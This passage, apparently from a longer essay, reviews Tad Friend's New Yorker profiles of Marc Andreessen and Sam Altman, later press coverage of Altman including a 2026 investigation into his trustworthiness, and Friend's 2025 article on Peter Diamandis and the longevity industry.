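In a passage that Philanthropy Daily reproduces, Friend calls Andreessen "an evangelist for the church of technology". Andreessen believed that new products would soon end "such primitive behaviors" as paying cash and eating cooked food. Bitcoin would replace cash, and Soylent, a meal in a bottle, would replace cooked food. Friend is plainly teasing him, since few people think of cooked food as a problem. But Friend also says that Andreessen is "very persuasive" in person, where he pours out data and answers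 objections before anyone raises them.

The Awl's *Utopia and/or Bust* quotes one of these arguments. Andreessen dismissed some criticisms as the ravings of "a self-hating software engineer". When Friend persisted, Andreessen replied that ordinary people love the iPhone, Google and Airbnb, and that only intellectuals worry. He said that technology would solve any environmental crisis hastened by a growing economy, and that anyone who doubted that poor people wanted all this should go to a Chinese village and ask. He thought the world would obviously be better with fifty Silicon Valleys, because over the past thirty years incomes in developing countries had risen, poverty had fallen and health had improved.

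Those trends are real, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from Silicon Valley. A Chinese village that grew richer in those years probably owed more to factories and trade than to Airbnb. Andreessen also relied on G.D.P. per capita, an average that can rise while many people gain little. The Awl noted Andreessen's fondness for arguing with "straw critics" and said his optimism made more sense once you saw that by technology he meant pure capitalism. It found it odd that he could imagine so much changing, but apparently not that people might one day look back on him and his peers as profiteers.

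Andreessen was less confident about his own business. Longreads (2015) quotes a section in which he considers the investor Naval Ravikant's view that venture capitalists were all just selling cash. "What if we're the most evolved dinosaur, and Naval is a bird?" Andreessen asked his partner, Ben Horowitz. Friend adds that more than half the technology companies that reached a billion-dollar valuation in the previous decade were based outside Silicon Valley. This was good news for Andreessen's wish to see fifty Silicon Valleys, but it threatened his firm, which depended on the original one. Friend also found a 2007 blog post, written before Andreessen became an investor, in which he told entrepreneurs that nothing their venture capitalist did was likely to decide whether they succeeded.

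Friend does not point out these tensions, in keeping with his belief that a story should raise a question without stating it. *Learning about and from VCs* (2015), a Lafayette College blog post, says that Friend must have meant readers to see a contradiction in something Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel agreed on, though he presented it positively. The blogger was less impressed by Andreessen's remark that the dot-com companies had been "five or six years too early", replying that in any boom some people get too far ahead of reality.

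### Sam Altman in 2016

Friend's profile of Sam Altman came out in October 2016, as "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online. The details below come from journalists who quoted or discussed the profile, not from the profile itself.

Altman was 31 and had been president of Y Combinator since 2014. Y Combinator trains start-ups in groups called batches and prepares them to compete for venture capital. Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe had all been through it. Its co-founder Paul Graham, who chose Altman for the job, had written in 2008 that you could parachute Altman onto an island full of cannibals and find him king five years later. Altman had also helped to found OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory less than a year old.

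In *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*, a *Fortune* column, Lashinsky (2016) called Friend's profile of Sam Altman "remarkable" and "a delightful read", though its 13 dense pages took him about two weeks to finish. He also found it "maddening" that a "socially awkward futurist" of 31 should get so much space. Altman had been only a modestly successful entrepreneur before he took over Y Combinator, and he expressed enormous ambitions "without a trace of irony". Lashinsky thought ideas like Altman's made Silicon Valley both fascinating and tedious.

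One of Altman's ideas was to pay everyone a stipend once robots were doing all the work. He reasoned that the money would free "that one person in a million who can create the next Apple". It is unusual to justify paying everyone by what so few would do with the money, but the argument makes more sense coming from someone who funded start-ups. Most start-ups fail, and their investors hope that a few very large successes will pay for the rest.

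Lashinsky's complaint about the length looks weaker now that Altman runs one of the most important A.I. companies in the world. Friend can't take all the credit for that, because he was profiling the president of Y Combinator six years before ChatGPT came out. But Lashinsky also recommended the article to anyone who wanted to understand Silicon Valley "in all its glory (and all its pity)". On that view, the 13 pages covered more than Altman, which is how Friend's nesting-doll stories are supposed to work.

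In the most quoted part of the profile, which is about his hobbies, Altman told Friend that he prepared for survival. He explained that when his friends got drunk, they talked about how the world would end. A Dutch laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu highly contagious five years earlier, and Altman thought the chance that someone would release a lethal synthetic virus within twenty years was now "nonzero". The other popular scenarios were an A.I. "that attacks us" and a nuclear war over scarce resources. He tried not to think about it too much, but he had guns, gold, antibiotics, potassium iodide, gas masks from the Israeli army and land in Big Sur that he could fly to.

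In May 2018, Friend published an essay about the fear of A.I., "How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?" Without an independent account of its argument, any statement of his conclusion would be a guess.

### How later writers used the profile

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days. Some journalists used Friend's profile to explain who Altman was. Fortune (2023) drew on it to report that by 2016 he owned five cars, including two McLarens and an old Tesla.

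The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks* searched Friend's profile for early signs of the crisis. Reuters had just reported that some OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a discovery that might threaten humanity. They thought it could be a step towards artificial general intelligence, or A.G.I., usually understood as a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. The Deep Dive set this news beside Altman's list of supplies, which its headline said he had "In Case AI Takes Over".

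That overstates what he told Friend. A.I. was one of three dangers he mentioned, and the supplies suit the other two better. Antibiotics treat infections, and potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. The Deep Dive also gave Silicon Valley too much credit for foreseeing Covid-19, since a "nonzero" chance over twenty years is a weak forecast.

Two months before the dismissal, *New York* magazine published a profile of Altman by Elizabeth Weil. In its report on that profile, Fortune (2023) called him "a relatively new figure on the world stage", seven years after Friend's 13-page profile. By then Altman was asking for limits on his industry. He had told a Senate hearing that A.I. could do great harm, and he told *New York* that he sympathized with the idea that something like OpenAI should be a government project.

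In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a much harsher article about Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that people close to Altman had privately doubted whether he could be trusted to lead the development of a technology as powerful as AI. Farrow and Marantz obtained memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later left to found rival companies. The article describes the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

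The two reporters discussed their work with David Remnick in WNYC's *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They had spent more than a year on it and talked to over a hundred people. That is only slightly more than the 60 to 100 conversations Friend has for a long piece, but they also had years of internal documents to work from, which OpenAI had hardly had time to produce in 2016.

Their account affects how far readers can rely on what Altman told Friend. Marantz said that between about 2014 and 2016 Altman developed an unusual sales pitch. Other technology bosses resented regulators, but Altman asked for regulation, saying that what he was building was terrifying. In May 2015, the month of the Andreessen profile, he e-mailed Musk to propose a Manhattan Project for A.I. The pitch also helped him recruit, because some of the researchers best able to build advanced A.I. were among the most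 afraid of it. Many of the people Marantz interviewed said Altman had to tell these researchers that he was as scared as they were.

Friend's profile came out near the end of this period, so it is good evidence of what Altman was saying in 2016 but weaker evidence of what he believed. The supplies and the land suggest that he did worry about disasters, since few people would buy land just to impress a reporter. They don't show how much he worried about A.I. in particular.

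Farrow described Altman as a people-pleaser who "very often wants what you want in this moment", and does not think he is a schemer. He also said Altman had gone from being "the safety guy" to something close to an opponent of regulation. Altman would dispute that. He told the reporters that his views had evolved and that he had to adapt to changing circumstances, which Farrow thought was not entirely unfair.

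Altman is a difficult subject for any interviewer. Remnick said that talking to him in 2023 had been "like interviewing a cloud". Friend's method depends on a subject who guards his story at first and later wants to explain it properly, so it may work less well on someone who can tell from the start what the interviewer would like to hear.

Altman's answer to the problem of A.I. and unemployment was much the same in 2026 as the one he had given Friend ten years earlier. He still favoured a universal basic income, and he told Farrow and Marantz that people without jobs would also be able to use ChatGPT to start companies. Farrow did not think Altman had considered the problem very deeply.

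### The longevity business

Altman has also put money into research on ageing, as has Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Both appear in Friend's August 2025 article, "How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It", which is largely a profile of Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur in his mid-sixties who started the X Prize for commercial spaceflight. Diamandis wants to live much longer partly so that he can set up a mining colony on the moon. Friend had written about the scientific quest for immortality before, and an older Dartmouth biography lists that subject with his Silicon Valley work.

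Friend discussed the article on WNYC radio in *Selling Eternal Life*. He said he chose Diamandis for his place at the centre of a loose movement with many parts. Diamandis runs venture funds, podcasts and a new X Prize for extending "healthspan", the years a person spends in good health. He also helped to start Fountain Life, a clinic that charges $21,500 a year to help its clients live longer. Friend said that clients who pay $85,000 to join the platinum club will "allegedly" live even longer.

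Diamandis takes more than 50 supplements each morning and uses three red-light devices, for his skin, his hair and the bacteria in his mouth. Friend says he is very diligent but also flies around the world giving talks, which may shorten his life. One of Diamandis's friends told Friend that he is "incredibly impatient" for someone who intends to live forever, and when a treatment fails, Diamandis moves on to the next problem.

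Friend thinks the methods known to work are the ones any doctor would recommend: sleep, exercise, a good diet, less stress and having friends. He cited a calculation by a Cleveland Clinic doctor that these could add more than 30 years of health, while supplements might add three or four. When the host asked whether any pill or supplement had conclusively been shown to extend life, he said, "The short answer is probably no." More than 85 per cent of treatments that work in mice fail in humans.

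He made a partial exception for GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic, which he had left out of the article for lack of space. He called them arguably the first broadly successful longevity drugs, because they seem to reduce addiction and delay dementia as well as lowering weight and blood sugar. They can also cause patients to lose muscle and sometimes bone.

Diamandis and others in the field, such as the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, expect A.I. to do much better. They argue that general advice can't allow for the different ways in which bodies fail. One person gets diabetes, another Alzheimer's and another a heart attack. An A.I. would examine a person's DNA, the chemical marks that help to control which genes are active, and the latest test results, then prescribe that person's pills, exercise and bedtime. Diamandis told Friend that A.I. was going to be the best physician in the world.

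On the radio, Friend attributed that claim to Diamandis. He himself said the movement's leaders are hoping that A.I. will "somehow" and "magically" work out what each of us should do, though he did not say this was impossible. His doubts fit with his remarks about supplements, because even perfect knowledge of a patient won't help much if no available treatment extends life. A.I. may well help find better treatments, but showing that one adds decades to human life could take decades.

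The brain is another difficulty because most of its neurons don't replace themselves. Some of the people Friend met want to copy all the connections in a person's brain and run them on a computer. At one of Diamandis's conferences, an entrepreneur showed a digital fruit fly that moved jerkily, groomed itself and supposedly avoided bitter tastes. Friend wondered how there could be bitter tastes in the cloud. A human customer would have to be dead first, because copying the brain would require a machine like "a deli slicer" to cut it finely enough.

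Friend is more sympathetic to the wish for a longer life than to most of these plans. He pointed out that lifespans have roughly doubled since 1900 and nobody complains. Someone who expects to reach 80 would be glad to reach 90 in good health, and it is hard to say where that person should stop. He also quoted Wallace Stevens's line that death is the mother of beauty, and did not choose between the two positions.

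He was more definite about the billionaires' motives. Diamandis sees them as selfless people who test risky treatments on themselves so that everyone else can later have them more safely and cheaply. Friend thought it "slightly more plausible" that men with so much money and power were angry that they would still have to die.

A caller asked what would happen to society if only the rich could live to 120 or 200. The very rich already outlive the very poor by at least a dozen years. Friend had put a similar question to Diamandis, asking him to imagine Vladimir Putin in power for a century or Bezos with $70 trillion. Diamandis suggested thinking about the benefits of having power in a few people's hands. He believes that A.I. will produce "universal abundance" and that smart, benevolent people will then make sure everyone gets a fair share.

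Friend said this required "even more hand-waving" than the idea that A.I. would work out how to make us live longer. Altman's stipend, whatever its faults, was a way of getting money to people, whereas Diamandis's plan relies on the rich being generous, possibly for several hundred years.
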